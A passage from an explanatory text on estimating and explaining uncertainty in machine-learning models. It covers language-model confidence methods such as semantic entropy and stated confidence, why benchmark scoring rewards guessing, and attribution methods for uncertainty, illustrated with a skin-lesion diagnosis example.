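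A clinic can check whether set size is informative by grouping held-out patients by the size of their sets and comparing how often the top diagnosis is right in each group. If it is right about as often for sets of three diagnoses as for sets of one, the clinic should not use set size to decide who needs a second look, even if overall coverage is exactly 90%.

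## Uncertainty in the answers of language models

The skin-lesion model can return only three diagnoses, so its probabilities, entropies and prediction sets all refer to those three. A language model that reads a description of patient B's lesion can answer with any sentence. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing each at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far.

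### Why free text is harder than labels

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. "This looks like a benign mole" and "Most likely a harmless naevus" give the same diagnosis, but they are different strings, so each gets only part of that diagnosis's probability. Longer answers also tend to get lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 5 tokens has a probability of 0.59 and one of 20 tokens has 0.12, even if they mean the same thing. Researchers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities to remove the effect of length. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that this averaging has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification. Many commercial interfaces don't provide token probabilities, so outsiders often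 can't do these calculations.

The question itself may also be unclear. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?", whose answer depends on the country. They cite a study that found this kind of ambiguity in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. A model's answers to the Harry Potter question may vary even if the model has learned every release date.

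### Confidence stated in the answer

The simplest method is to prompt the model for verbalised confidence, a probability or phrase of certainty included in its answer. For example, the prompt might ask for a diagnosis and the probability that it is correct. This takes one query and doesn't require access to token probabilities. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of the answer, so it may not match how often the model gives that diagnosis when asked repeatedly, or how often the diagnosis is right.

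*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) made the best-known early case for this method. It studied chatbots fine-tuned with human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. This training can make token probabilities less well calibrated, because it shifts probability towards the preferred answer instead of matching how often each answer is right. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) describes a similar trade-off, in which training after the initial stage reduces false statements but worsens calibration.

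The table gives ChatGPT's expected calibration error in June 2023 on trivia questions, science exam questions and questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Source of the confidence | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Science (SciQ) | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers that agree | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| Stated probability, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
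| Stated probabilities, two guesses | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| Stated probabilities, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Phrase such as "likely", converted to a number | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology, where considering alternatives makes people less overconfident. The phrases in the last row had an advantage because the researchers used a form of recalibration, converting each phrase to the model's accuracy on other questions where it had used that phrase.

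Better calibration did not always come with better discrimination. On the misconception questions, asking for four guesses instead of one nearly halved the calibration error, but the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered fell from 0.545 to 0.455. This area is larger when confident answers are more often right.

The confidence a model states also depends on how the user asks for it. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept the answers to 100 trivia questions fixed and asked two models for their confidence again, using reworded but equivalent prompts. The scores changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. If a system accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, the new wording would have reversed 4% to 9% of its decisions.

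### Agreement between sampled answers

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that was asked for the target of the drug sotorasib. Given the same prompt, it sometimes answered "KRAS G12C", which is correct, and sometimes "KRAS G12D", which is not. They call such errors confabulations, meaning claims that are wrong and also arbitrary, in that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling.

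To measure this variation without counting differences in wording, they introduced semantic entropy, the entropy of a language model's sampled answers after those with the same meaning are grouped. The calculation has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten in most of their experiments.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model judges this.
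3. Add up the probability of each group and calculate the entropy. If token probabilities are unavailable, use the share of answers in each group.

Suppose a language model gives ten differently worded answers about patient B. Six mean "mole", three mean "melanoma" and one means "psoriasis". The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

Grouping the answers by wording would put each of the ten in its own group and give an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. This entropy would be the same if all ten differently worded answers meant "mole", whereas the semantic entropy would be zero.

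| Ten differently worded answers | Entropy of the wordings | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Six "mole", three "melanoma", one "psoriasis" | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| All "mole", and the lesion is a mole | 2.30 | 0 |
| All "mole", and the lesion is a melanoma | 2.30 | 0 |

The grouping step can go wrong. A model asked when a television service was launched sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method treated them as different answers and reported high uncertainty. "Skin cancer" and "melanoma" would cause the same problem.

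Other methods measure how much each pair of answers agrees instead of sorting the answers into groups. One such score, Deg, is one minus the average agreement over all pairs of answers, including each answer paired with itself. If agreement is 1 for answers with the same diagnosis and 0 for answers with different diagnoses, the ten answers about patient B score 1 − (36 + 9 + 1)/100 = 0.54. This is the chance that two answers picked at random, with repeats allowed, give different diagnoses. Partial agreement, such as between "skin cancer" and "melanoma", can count as 0.5 instead of 0.

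All these scores depend on how the analyst samples answers. Lowering the sampling temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely. If each diagnosis were a single token, halving the temperature would change the proportions from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and the entropy would fall from 0.90 to 0.59. Farquhar and colleagues did not find their method particularly sensitive to such details, but scores from different settings are not directly comparable. Small samples also miss rare answers. If a model answers "melanoma" 10% of the time, five samples have a 59% chance of missing it.

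Long answers need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can differ just because they cover different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and divided them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the researchers calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim.

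### Errors that repeat

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of measuring agreement. If a model calls a melanoma a mole in all ten answers, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if all ten were right. Sampling more answers would not help. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not designed for consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data.

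Errors can often recur when a language model is sampled again. Meyer and colleagues compared each answer with three further samples. For one of their models, all three samples repeated the mistake in four of its nine errors. For the other, all three did so in two of its eight.

In the same test, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement did, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement. These figures are imprecise because there were so few wrong answers. The AUROCs for stated confidence also look unusually high. In the June 2026 benchmark *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, a single stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.79 on trivia questions for four other models.

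### Judging an answer and reading internal activity

A model can also judge its own answer. In P(True), the analyst gives the model several sampled answers, repeats the main one and asks whether it is true or false. The confidence is the probability the model gives the token for "true". If the interface doesn't show that probability, the analyst can ask many times and use the share of "true" replies, as Tian and colleagues did. In their ChatGPT tests, this gave slightly worse calibration than the share of sampled answers that agreed.

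An analyst with access to the weights can train a probe, a small model that takes the language model's internal activity as input. The analyst runs the language model on questions with known answers, records the activity in its last layer and notes whether each answer was right. The analyst then fits a logistic regression, which has the same form as the two-label melanoma score, to predict from that activity whether an answer is right. The probe needs no additional samples for a new question.

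Farquhar and colleagues compared these methods on five sets of questions and six models, including versions of Llama 2 with up to 70 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning and 0.687 for a probe. The probe did worse when it was trained on questions from a different data set than the test questions. The researchers also noted that P(True) seemed to improve with model size.

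They infer from the probe's lower score that confabulations make up much of the total error, since a probe could in principle also detect other kinds of mistake. This is only suggestive, because a simple regression on one layer may be poor at detecting any kind of mistake.

### Comparisons in 2026

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* tested 24 methods on four models: two versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Three of the four data sets required open-ended answers, one to trivia questions, one to multi-step factual questions, and one to questions in a conversation about a passage. The fourth was a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Each test used 500 questions, and methods based on repeated sampling generally drew five answers to each.

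The table gives averages over the four models for some of the methods.

| Method | Open-ended: AUROC | Open-ended: calibration error | Multiple choice: AUROC | Multiple choice: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in one answer | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Stated probabilities for several answers | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| The same, averaged over repeated responses | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
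| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Deg | 0.78 | 0.14 | Not tested | Not tested |
| SteerConf | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| T3 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.86 | 0.13 |

For open-ended questions, the method in the second and third rows prompts the model for several candidate answers and a "none of the above" option, with probabilities that sum to 1. T3 prompts the model to argue for every option before stating any probabilities, so it works only when the options are known. Because entropy and Deg scores are not probabilities, the benchmark converts them before measuring calibration, which makes their calibration errors less comparable than their AUROCs.

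SteerConf asks the same question with prompts that encourage different degrees of caution. It multiplies the average stated confidence by a factor for how steady the confidence is, and by the share of prompts that produced the most common answer. Suppose three prompts produce confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and two of the three answers agree. The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.16, so the result is

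0.7 × 1 / (1 + 0.16/0.7) × 2/3 = 0.38

No method performed best in every case. SteerConf had the best average AUROC on open-ended questions, but it was badly miscalibrated for GPT-5-mini on the conversation data, where the model answered 96% of questions correctly and SteerConf's confidence was off by 44 percentage points on average. The benchmark paper attributes this to the model's strong reaction to the most cautious prompt. For the same model, asking for one answer and a confidence score gave the best calibration on open-ended questions.

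GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 are the newest models in the benchmark, though neither is among the leading models of late 2026. The figures below are for a single answer with a stated confidence.

| Model | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: calibration error | Several-step facts: accuracy | Several-step facts: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48% | 0.48 | 26% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 0.07 | 56% | 0.32 |
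| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 0.05 | 62% | 0.12 |

The stronger models look much better calibrated, partly because they are usually right, so high stated confidence matches their accuracy. On the conversation data, GPT-5-mini's calibration error was only 0.01, but its AUROC was 0.68, so its stated confidence was a mediocre guide to which answers were wrong. The harder questions test calibration better, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was very overconfident on them.

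*The Origins of Stochasticity*, another comparison from June 2026, tested 21 methods, including some that need access to the model, on trivia, arithmetic word problems and programming. It found that Deg and a related method based on agreement performed best overall. Deg was also among the best sampling methods in the first benchmark, although the two papers tested different sets of methods and tasks. Both found that rankings change with the task, so a developer who wants to use one of these scores should test several on questions like those the system will receive.

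### Why training can reward confident guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical explanation for confident false statements. It begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The model can be well calibrated and still make many false statements. For example, if nothing in the text reveals a person's birthday, the model might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. That distribution is sensible, but each sentence drawn from it states one date as fact, and 364 in 365 of those sentences are false.

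Their proof compares generating statements with the easier task of judging whether a statement is valid. Any language model can do the second task if one counts a statement as valid when its probability exceeds a certain threshold. Suppose half the test statements are valid and the rest are random errors. Then

error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid statements / possible errors) − δ

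where δ is a measure of miscalibration that they argue is small after pretraining. For birthdays that follow no pattern and never appear in the training data, judging is no better than chance, with an error rate near 0.5. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the bound on the error rate in generated text is close to 1. A related result predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

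Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, and their best guess on each of the other 30 has a 20% chance of being right. Model A declines those 30 questions and scores 70 with no false answers. Model B guesses, and on average scores 76 with 24 false answers, so developers who choose models by such scores will choose B.

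Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because they doubt that a few extra tests for false statements would outweigh all the other tests. For example, if each wrong answer lost a model three points, guessing would raise its expected score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. Model A would still score 70, but model B's expected score would be only 70 + 6 − 72 = 4. The argument shows that the usual scoring favours guessing, but not how many of a particular model's errors are due to that scoring.

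### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also change the reward used in training so that it depends on the stated confidence. One simple reward gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty for the confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states q, the expected reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the probability that the answer is right. For an answer with a 20% chance of being right, stating 100% earns −0.60 on average and stating 20% earns 0.04. When q equals p, the average reward is p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Unlike a penalty for wrong answers, this reward never makes declining better than answering, and it favours giving a doubtful answer with low confidence.

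The formula describes what training rewards, but the model has to learn to estimate p from a limited set of questions. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied this kind of learning without rewarding stated confidence. They fine-tuned ten small open-weight models, each with a probe, to predict their own accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it. They defined accuracy as the probability that the original model gave to the correct option, and trained the models to minimise the squared difference between this probability and the prediction.

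The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the training and test questions came from different topics or types of calculation. On the test questions, the models' stated confidence before training had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04), while the probe's predictions after training had a correlation of 0.73. This difference reflects the change in how confidence was obtained as well as the effect of training, but the improvement appeared for every model and data set.

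Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with the consistency of the model's answers, which they defined as one minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum. Consistency can be high when accuracy is low. If a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01, its accuracy is 0.01 but its consistency is 0.88.

On medical questions, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model often predicted high accuracy for questions on which it consistently chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science and medicine, their predictions again correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy.

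The same pattern appeared for individual questions. The less a question resembled the training data, the closer the predicted accuracy tended to be to consistency rather than actual accuracy. Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned how concentrated their own answers were, which they could use for any question, and how well they performed on familiar kinds of question, which did not carry over to other subjects.

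Consistency is still useful, because a capable model is usually right when its answers agree. But on questions unlike its training data, a model trained to predict its own accuracy seems to miss errors that it makes every time, as semantic entropy does. A hospital that trains a model's confidence on common skin conditions should therefore not assume that this confidence will be reliable for rare ones. The experiment used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that answered without reasoning first, so larger models that reason at length may behave differently.

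### Unclear requests and agents that can ask

All these tests assume that each question has one right answer and that the model must reply at once. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that language-model agents, which can hold a conversation and look things up, need a broader approach. They propose research in three areas.

The first is underspecification, where the user has left out information or has not made the task clear. If x is the request, y the response and t a possible task, then

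P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | t) P(t | x) dt

The spread of a model's answers includes uncertainty about what the user wants and about facts missing from the question. Suppose a model has learned a film's release dates in two countries, and a user asks for the date without naming the country. If five of ten answers give one date and five give the other, the semantic entropy is 0.69 nats. Specifying the country in the question would reduce it to zero, but more training on film dates would not reduce it.

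Kirchhof and colleagues call the second area interactive learning, in which an agent asks follow-up questions to solve the current problem. An agent could choose the question expected to reduce its uncertainty most, as developers do when they choose which cases to label for training. But a patient may not know whether a lesion has changed, and may give up if the agent asks too many questions. Some users, such as elderly people or young students, may need more guidance to describe their problem.

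An agent also has to recognise when a request is unclear. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a test in which the best model, GPT-3.5, identified ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. People rated only 53% of the follow-up questions as helpful. That model is several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to current agents.

The third area is how an agent should express the uncertainty that remains. It could describe the competing answers, why it cannot decide between them and what information would help, instead of giving a single number. For patient B, it might write that the lesion is probably a mole, that melanoma is also plausible because of the irregular border, and that a biopsy would settle the question. Kirchhof and colleagues compare this to a prediction set, which should be as small as possible while covering the likely answers. The description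 also has to match the model's own distribution of answers. A standard list of skin diseases copied from the training data could sound just as careful without reflecting how uncertain the model was.

Kirchhof and colleagues discuss objections to these proposals. One is that agents might learn when to ask questions simply by imitating records of good conversations, such as those of customer-service staff filling in a form. They accept this for standard situations, but warn that an agent trained this way might ask for something the user has already said. They also agree that numbers are better than descriptions when the recipient is another computer program, which can compare a number with a threshold much more easily than it can interpret a paragraph.

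## Explaining the uncertainty, and the uncertainty of explanations

When the melanoma score for patient B is uncertain, a doctor may ask which measurements cause the uncertainty. The doctor may also ask how far to trust an explanation of the score, such as the claim that border irregularity contributed 1.2 to it. Researchers often use the same tools for both questions, so the answers are easy to confuse.

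Two hypothetical models show the difference. Both give the average patient a score of −2.0 and patient B a score of −0.6, but they weight the measurements differently. Patient B's lesion is 4 mm wider and two points more irregular than average.

| | Diameter | Border irregularity | Age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model (weights 0.3 and 0.4) | 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
| Second model (weights 0.1 and 0.8) | 0.4 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 1.4 |
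| Variance between models | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

The models make exactly the same prediction, but border irregularity matters twice as much in one as in the other. A doctor who saw both would have good reason to doubt that the border was mainly responsible for the score, though no new reason to doubt the score itself.

### Finding a similar patient the model is sure about

*Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017) is an early attempt to find the features behind a model's uncertainty. It measures how much a slight change in one feature changes the aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, treating each separately. A feature that strongly affects aleatoric uncertainty probably interacts with something unrecorded. If a feature strongly affects epistemic uncertainty, it may be worth monitoring and keeping within the range where the model is confident.

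A small change can also point towards inputs that make no sense. Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020), in *Getting a CLUE*, therefore look for a complete, plausible input on which the model would be more certain. Their method, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), has four steps:

1. Train a variational autoencoder on past patients. This is a pair of networks, one of which compresses a patient's measurements into a short code while the other turns codes back into measurements. The second network tends to produce measurements that resemble real patients'.
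2. Compress the uncertain patient's measurements, x₀, into a code.
3. Adjust the code step by step to make H(y | x) + d(x, x₀) as small as possible. Here x is the set of measurements that the code produces, H is the model's entropy for them, and d is a penalty for moving away from the original patient.
4. Compare the final measurements with the original ones and highlight the features that changed most.

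For patient B, lowering the border irregularity from 5 to 2 would reduce the probability of melanoma from 0.35 to 0.08 and the entropy from 0.65 to 0.29 nats. Changing the age from 35 to −10 would have the same effect on the score. The autoencoder is meant to rule out the second change. The doctor can conclude from the first change that the irregular border makes the prediction uncertain, but not that a second measurement of the border would give 2.

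CLUE worked best on complicated inputs. On 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, it balanced removing uncertainty with staying close to the original better than two alternatives did. On law-school records with four features, a method that masks some features and fills them in did better. The skin-lesion model, with three features, is more like the law-school case.

Antorán and colleagues also tested whether CLUE helps people understand when a model is uncertain. They showed machine-learning graduate students one case where a model was uncertain and one where it was certain, then asked whether the model would be certain about a third. Ten students took each version of the test.

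| How the certain case was chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| CLUE | 82% |
| By another person, as a good match | 62% |
| At random | 62% |
| By a small step in the direction that lowers uncertainty fastest | 53% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the last method hardly helped. The result is good evidence that people can learn to predict a model's uncertainty from CLUE explanations, at least on simple tables of data. It doesn't show whether a doctor with a CLUE explanation would make better decisions.

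CLUE can also mislead if its autoencoder is too simple. The autoencoder then smooths out unusual details it can't reproduce, and CLUE highlights those details whether or not they made the classifier uncertain. More powerful autoencoders reduced this problem in the experiments. CLUE also needs to calculate how the uncertainty changes with the input, which an outsider can't do exactly with a black-box model.

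There may be several ways to make a model certain. Raising patient B's border irregularity to 9.7 would also lower the entropy, to 0.33 nats, but the model would then give melanoma a 90% probability. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) extends CLUE to produce a varied set of answers for one input. It also presents a faster version that summarises the changes for groups of inputs. A doctor should probably see both changes for patient B, since a smoother border would be reassuring and a rougher one alarming.

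### Shapley values for entropy

Shapley values can divide up any number that depends on the features, including entropy. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) keep the usual formula but replace the prediction with the entropy of the outcome. Their method works with any model that provides an uncertainty estimate, so it suits black-box models better than CLUE does.

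The method can detect features that ordinary attributions miss. Suppose a model predicts the depth of a melanoma from whether the lesion is narrow or wide and whether the nurse measured it with callipers or by eye. Half of the lesions are wide, and the nurse uses callipers for half of the narrow lesions and half of the wide ones. Narrow lesions are typically 2 mm deep and wide ones 4 mm. When the nurse uses callipers, the depth is typical for the lesion's width 98% of the time and 1 mm less the other 2%. When the nurse measures by eye, the depth is equally likely to be typical, 1 mm less or 1 mm more.

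For a patient with a wide lesion measured with callipers, the attributions are:

| | Predicted depth | Entropy, averaging over the unknown features | Entropy, given only the known features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 2.99 mm | 0.60 | 1.46 |
| Wide lesion | +1.00 | 0.00 | −0.63 |
| Measured with callipers | −0.01 | −0.50 | −0.72 |
| This patient | 3.98 mm | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the middle column, the callipers remove 0.50 of the 0.60 nats of uncertainty. They barely change the predicted depth, though, so an ordinary explanation would make them seem unimportant.

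The last two columns differ because they define an absent feature differently. In the middle column, the calculation works out the entropy for wide and narrow lesions separately and averages the results. Width gets nothing, because both widths have the same spread. In the last column, someone who doesn't know the width can't tell whether the depth is near 2 mm or near 4 mm, so learning the width removes a lot of uncertainty. (The last column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.)

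Both definitions are reasonable. The middle one, which Watson and colleagues used in their experiments, explains why the model is more certain about this patient than about others. The last one explains how much each fact reveals about the depth, but it is harder to compute because it requires the distribution of outcomes for every group of known features.

One test used artificial data with ten features, five of which affected only the average outcome and five only its spread. Shapley values for the prediction stayed near zero for the features that affected only the spread, while those for the variance stayed near zero for the features that affected only the average. Another test added noise to one feature in the test data, and the entropy attributions correctly identified that feature. The method also works on text. In a film review, it traced a model's uncertainty to the sentence "This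 is not Great Cinema but I was most entertained".

The same idea applies to other measures of uncertainty. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) divides the width and the end points of a conformal prediction interval among the features. A doctor could use this to see why one patient's range of likely depths is much wider than another's.

### Adding an output for the variance

Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, a 2025 conference paper, propose a simpler method for numerical predictions. They add a second output to a network, so that it predicts both the mean μ and the variance σ² of the outcome. They first train it to predict the mean, then switch to a loss that also depends on the variance:

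log σ² + (y − μ)² / σ²

If the squared errors for a certain kind of patient average 0.25, this loss is lowest on average when the network predicts a variance of 0.25. Any attribution method can then explain the variance output as it would explain a prediction. This approach doesn't require an autoencoder, and a developer can add the variance output to an already trained network.

Iversen and colleagues tested their method on artificial data in which they knew which features controlled the noise, and on real tables and images. It did better than CLUE and the method of Watson and colleagues in most settings. They point out that it could reveal, for example, that a model is less certain about some age groups even when the training data include equal numbers from each. The method explains only aleatoric uncertainty, so it would not help a developer find groups with too few records.

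### Explaining disagreement in an ensemble

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, instead explain the variance of an ensemble's predictions. If each model's prediction is the sum of its attributions, the variance of the predictions is

Σ Var(φᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(φᵢ, φⱼ)

where φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, the first sum runs over all features and the second over all pairs. The covariances show how features increase or reduce uncertainty together. This is why a standard attribution method, which gives each feature one number, can miss much of what makes an ensemble uncertain.

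In the two models at the start of this section, diameter and border irregularity each have a variance of 0.16, and their covariance is −0.16. The variance of the prediction is therefore 0.16 + 0.16 − 0.32 = 0, as it should be when the models make identical predictions. Someone who looked only at the individual variances would wrongly conclude that both features made patient B's prediction uncertain. Those variances measure how unstable the explanation is, but measuring the uncertainty of the prediction also requires the covariances.

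### Several outcomes at once

If a model predicts several related outcomes, a feature can affect how those outcomes depend on each other. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) extends entropy attributions to this case.

Suppose a patient has two lesions, each with a 0.5 chance of being malignant. In the half of patients who test positive for a certain gene, the two lesions always have the same diagnosis, while in the rest the diagnoses are independent. The entropy of each lesion's diagnosis is 0.69 nats whatever the test result, so the result gets an attribution of zero for each lesion. But the joint entropy of the two diagnoses is 0.69 nats for patients with the gene and 1.39 for the others. A positive test therefore lowers the joint entropy by 0.35 nats from its average of 1.04.

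Koenen and colleagues calculate attributions for each outcome alone, for each outcome given the earlier ones (conditional), and for all outcomes together (joint). The conditional attributions always add up to the joint ones. In the example, a positive gene test contributes 0 for the first lesion and −0.35 for the second lesion given the first. A doctor can see from this that the gene matters only once one diagnosis is available.

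They also explained forecasts of bicycle rentals for eight two-hour periods in a day. On one weekend, the temperature at 6 a.m. made the whole forecast less uncertain but made the periods depend on each other more. Separate explanations for each period could not have shown the second effect.

### Reading uncertainty from reconstruction errors

These methods calculate an uncertainty estimate and then explain it. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, build the estimate from the features, so that the explanation comes with it. They train an extra network to reconstruct a patient's measurements from the prediction model's internal representation. A large error suggests that the patient is unlike those in the training data. Their score, egRUE, gives more weight to errors in features that mattered for the prediction:

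uncertainty = Σ wⱼ |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|

Here xⱼ is the true value of feature j, x̂ⱼ is its reconstruction, and wⱼ is the feature's share of the total absolute attribution. Patient B's attributions were 0.8 for diameter, 1.2 for border irregularity and −0.6 for age, so the weights are 0.31, 0.46 and 0.23. If the reconstruction errors were 0.2, 1.0 and 0.6 standard deviations, the uncertainty would be 0.06 + 0.46 + 0.14 = 0.66, with 70% of it due to border irregularity.

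Wang and colleagues tested the score on four datasets: two cancer-screening tables, a set of retinal scans and a set of blood-cell images. It detected wrong predictions at least as well as seven other types of estimate on all four. Its biggest advantage was in recognising retinal diseases absent from the training data, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.73 for the next best method. On colorectal cancer, however, plain entropy correlated more closely with the model's loss than the score did (0.70 compared with 0.60).

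This mixed result makes sense. Reconstruction errors are good at revealing unfamiliar patients, but a patient can have typical measurements that moles and melanomas share. The network would reconstruct those measurements well even though the two diagnoses were almost equally likely. Wang and colleagues also prove that their score bounds the prediction error from above and below, but the proof assumes that the network's layers are invertible, meaning they lose no information. Many networks compress their inputs, so the guarantee may not apply to them.

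In one example, the score attributed 0.48 of a total uncertainty of 0.92 to a patient being a smoker. An oncologist replied that doctors needed to know how much the patient smoked, not just whether they did. The attribution did not identify this new feature, but it showed someone with the right knowledge where the problem was.

The paper also includes a study with five medical experts. Using only uncertainty scores, they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Explanations tended to raise their confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions that had high uncertainty. When the model was wrong but had low uncertainty, the effect was mixed, and the experts reported more confidence in four responses. In those cases, they said the explanation matched their own doubts, so an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing by sounding sensible.

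### Eight tests, no single winner

If methods disagree about which feature makes a model uncertain, we need a way to tell which method to believe. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* compares attributions of ensemble variance on eight metrics, using a table of wine measurements and images of handwritten digits. It uses the variance of each feature's attribution but leaves out the covariances.

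The table gives five of the metrics for three attribution methods on the wine data, using Monte Carlo dropout for the ensemble. Integrated Gradients adds up the effect of moving each feature gradually from a baseline to its actual value. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's predictions for many altered versions of the input. SHAP here estimates Shapley values by sampling.

| Test | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | LIME |
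|---|---|---|---|
| Do repeated runs rank the features in the same order? (1 is best) | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Does the attribution change a lot when the input changes slightly? (lower is better) | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Does uncertainty fall when the top features are replaced? (lower is better) | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Does a deliberately distorted feature move up the ranking? (higher is better) | 0.72 | −0.50 | −2.01 |
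| How evenly is the attribution spread? (2.40 is perfectly even) | 1.70 | 2.38 | 2.36 |

SHAP looks worst on the first test and best on the second, and the last row suggests why. SHAP's attributions were almost perfectly even across the 11 features, so tiny random differences determined how the features ranked. An almost even spread may also change little when the input does, in which case SHAP would score well on the second test because its attributions are uninformative.

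This is not a fair test of SHAP in general, because explaining an ensemble by the variance of its attributions assumes that the attribution method adds no randomness of its own. SHAP and LIME both sample randomly here, so part of the variance comes from the sampling. The researchers expected this and included the two methods to check whether the metrics would detect it.

The metrics also have faults. Replacing a feature can make an input more unusual and so increase the model's uncertainty, even if the attribution was right. On the digit images, distorted patches moved down the ranking for every method, which may be because of the attributions or the way the test distorted the images. Two metrics meant to measure whether uncertainty is attributed to the right features were almost uncorrelated. The study is small, with 100 cases in each of five rounds, but it gives developers good reason not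 to choose a method based on one score.

### Why the same prediction can have different explanations

Attributions vary for three main reasons, and a developer has to deal with each differently.

The first is random sampling. With 40 features, the exact Shapley formula needs more than 500 billion groups for each feature, so software usually samples some of them. Even with three features, a sample can give the wrong answer. On the probability scale, patient B's border contributes 0.20 on average, but between 0.13 and 0.27 depending on which features come before it. An estimate from 100 random orders would have a standard error of about 0.004. With enough computation, the sample can be made large enough that this error is negligible.

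A feature's contribution depends on the choice of reference data, which more sampling cannot settle. Patient B's border contributes 1.2 to the score relative to the clinic's average patient. Relative to the average patient in a general practice where the average irregularity is 1 instead of 3, the same border would contribute 2.4. Researchers also disagree about how to fill in absent features. Watson and colleagues describe three options: treating the features as independent, modeling how they occur together, or using knowledge of what causes what. They leave the choice to the user because each option makes sense in some settings.

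Finally, equally accurate models can base a prediction on different features. If wide lesions usually have irregular borders, the training data may not determine how much weight each feature should get, so both models at the start of this section could fit about equally well. Antorán and colleagues argue that random details of training, such as the starting weights, affect explanations of uncertain predictions especially strongly. They therefore recommend explaining the prediction when the model is certain and the uncertainty when it isn't.

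### Intervals around attributions

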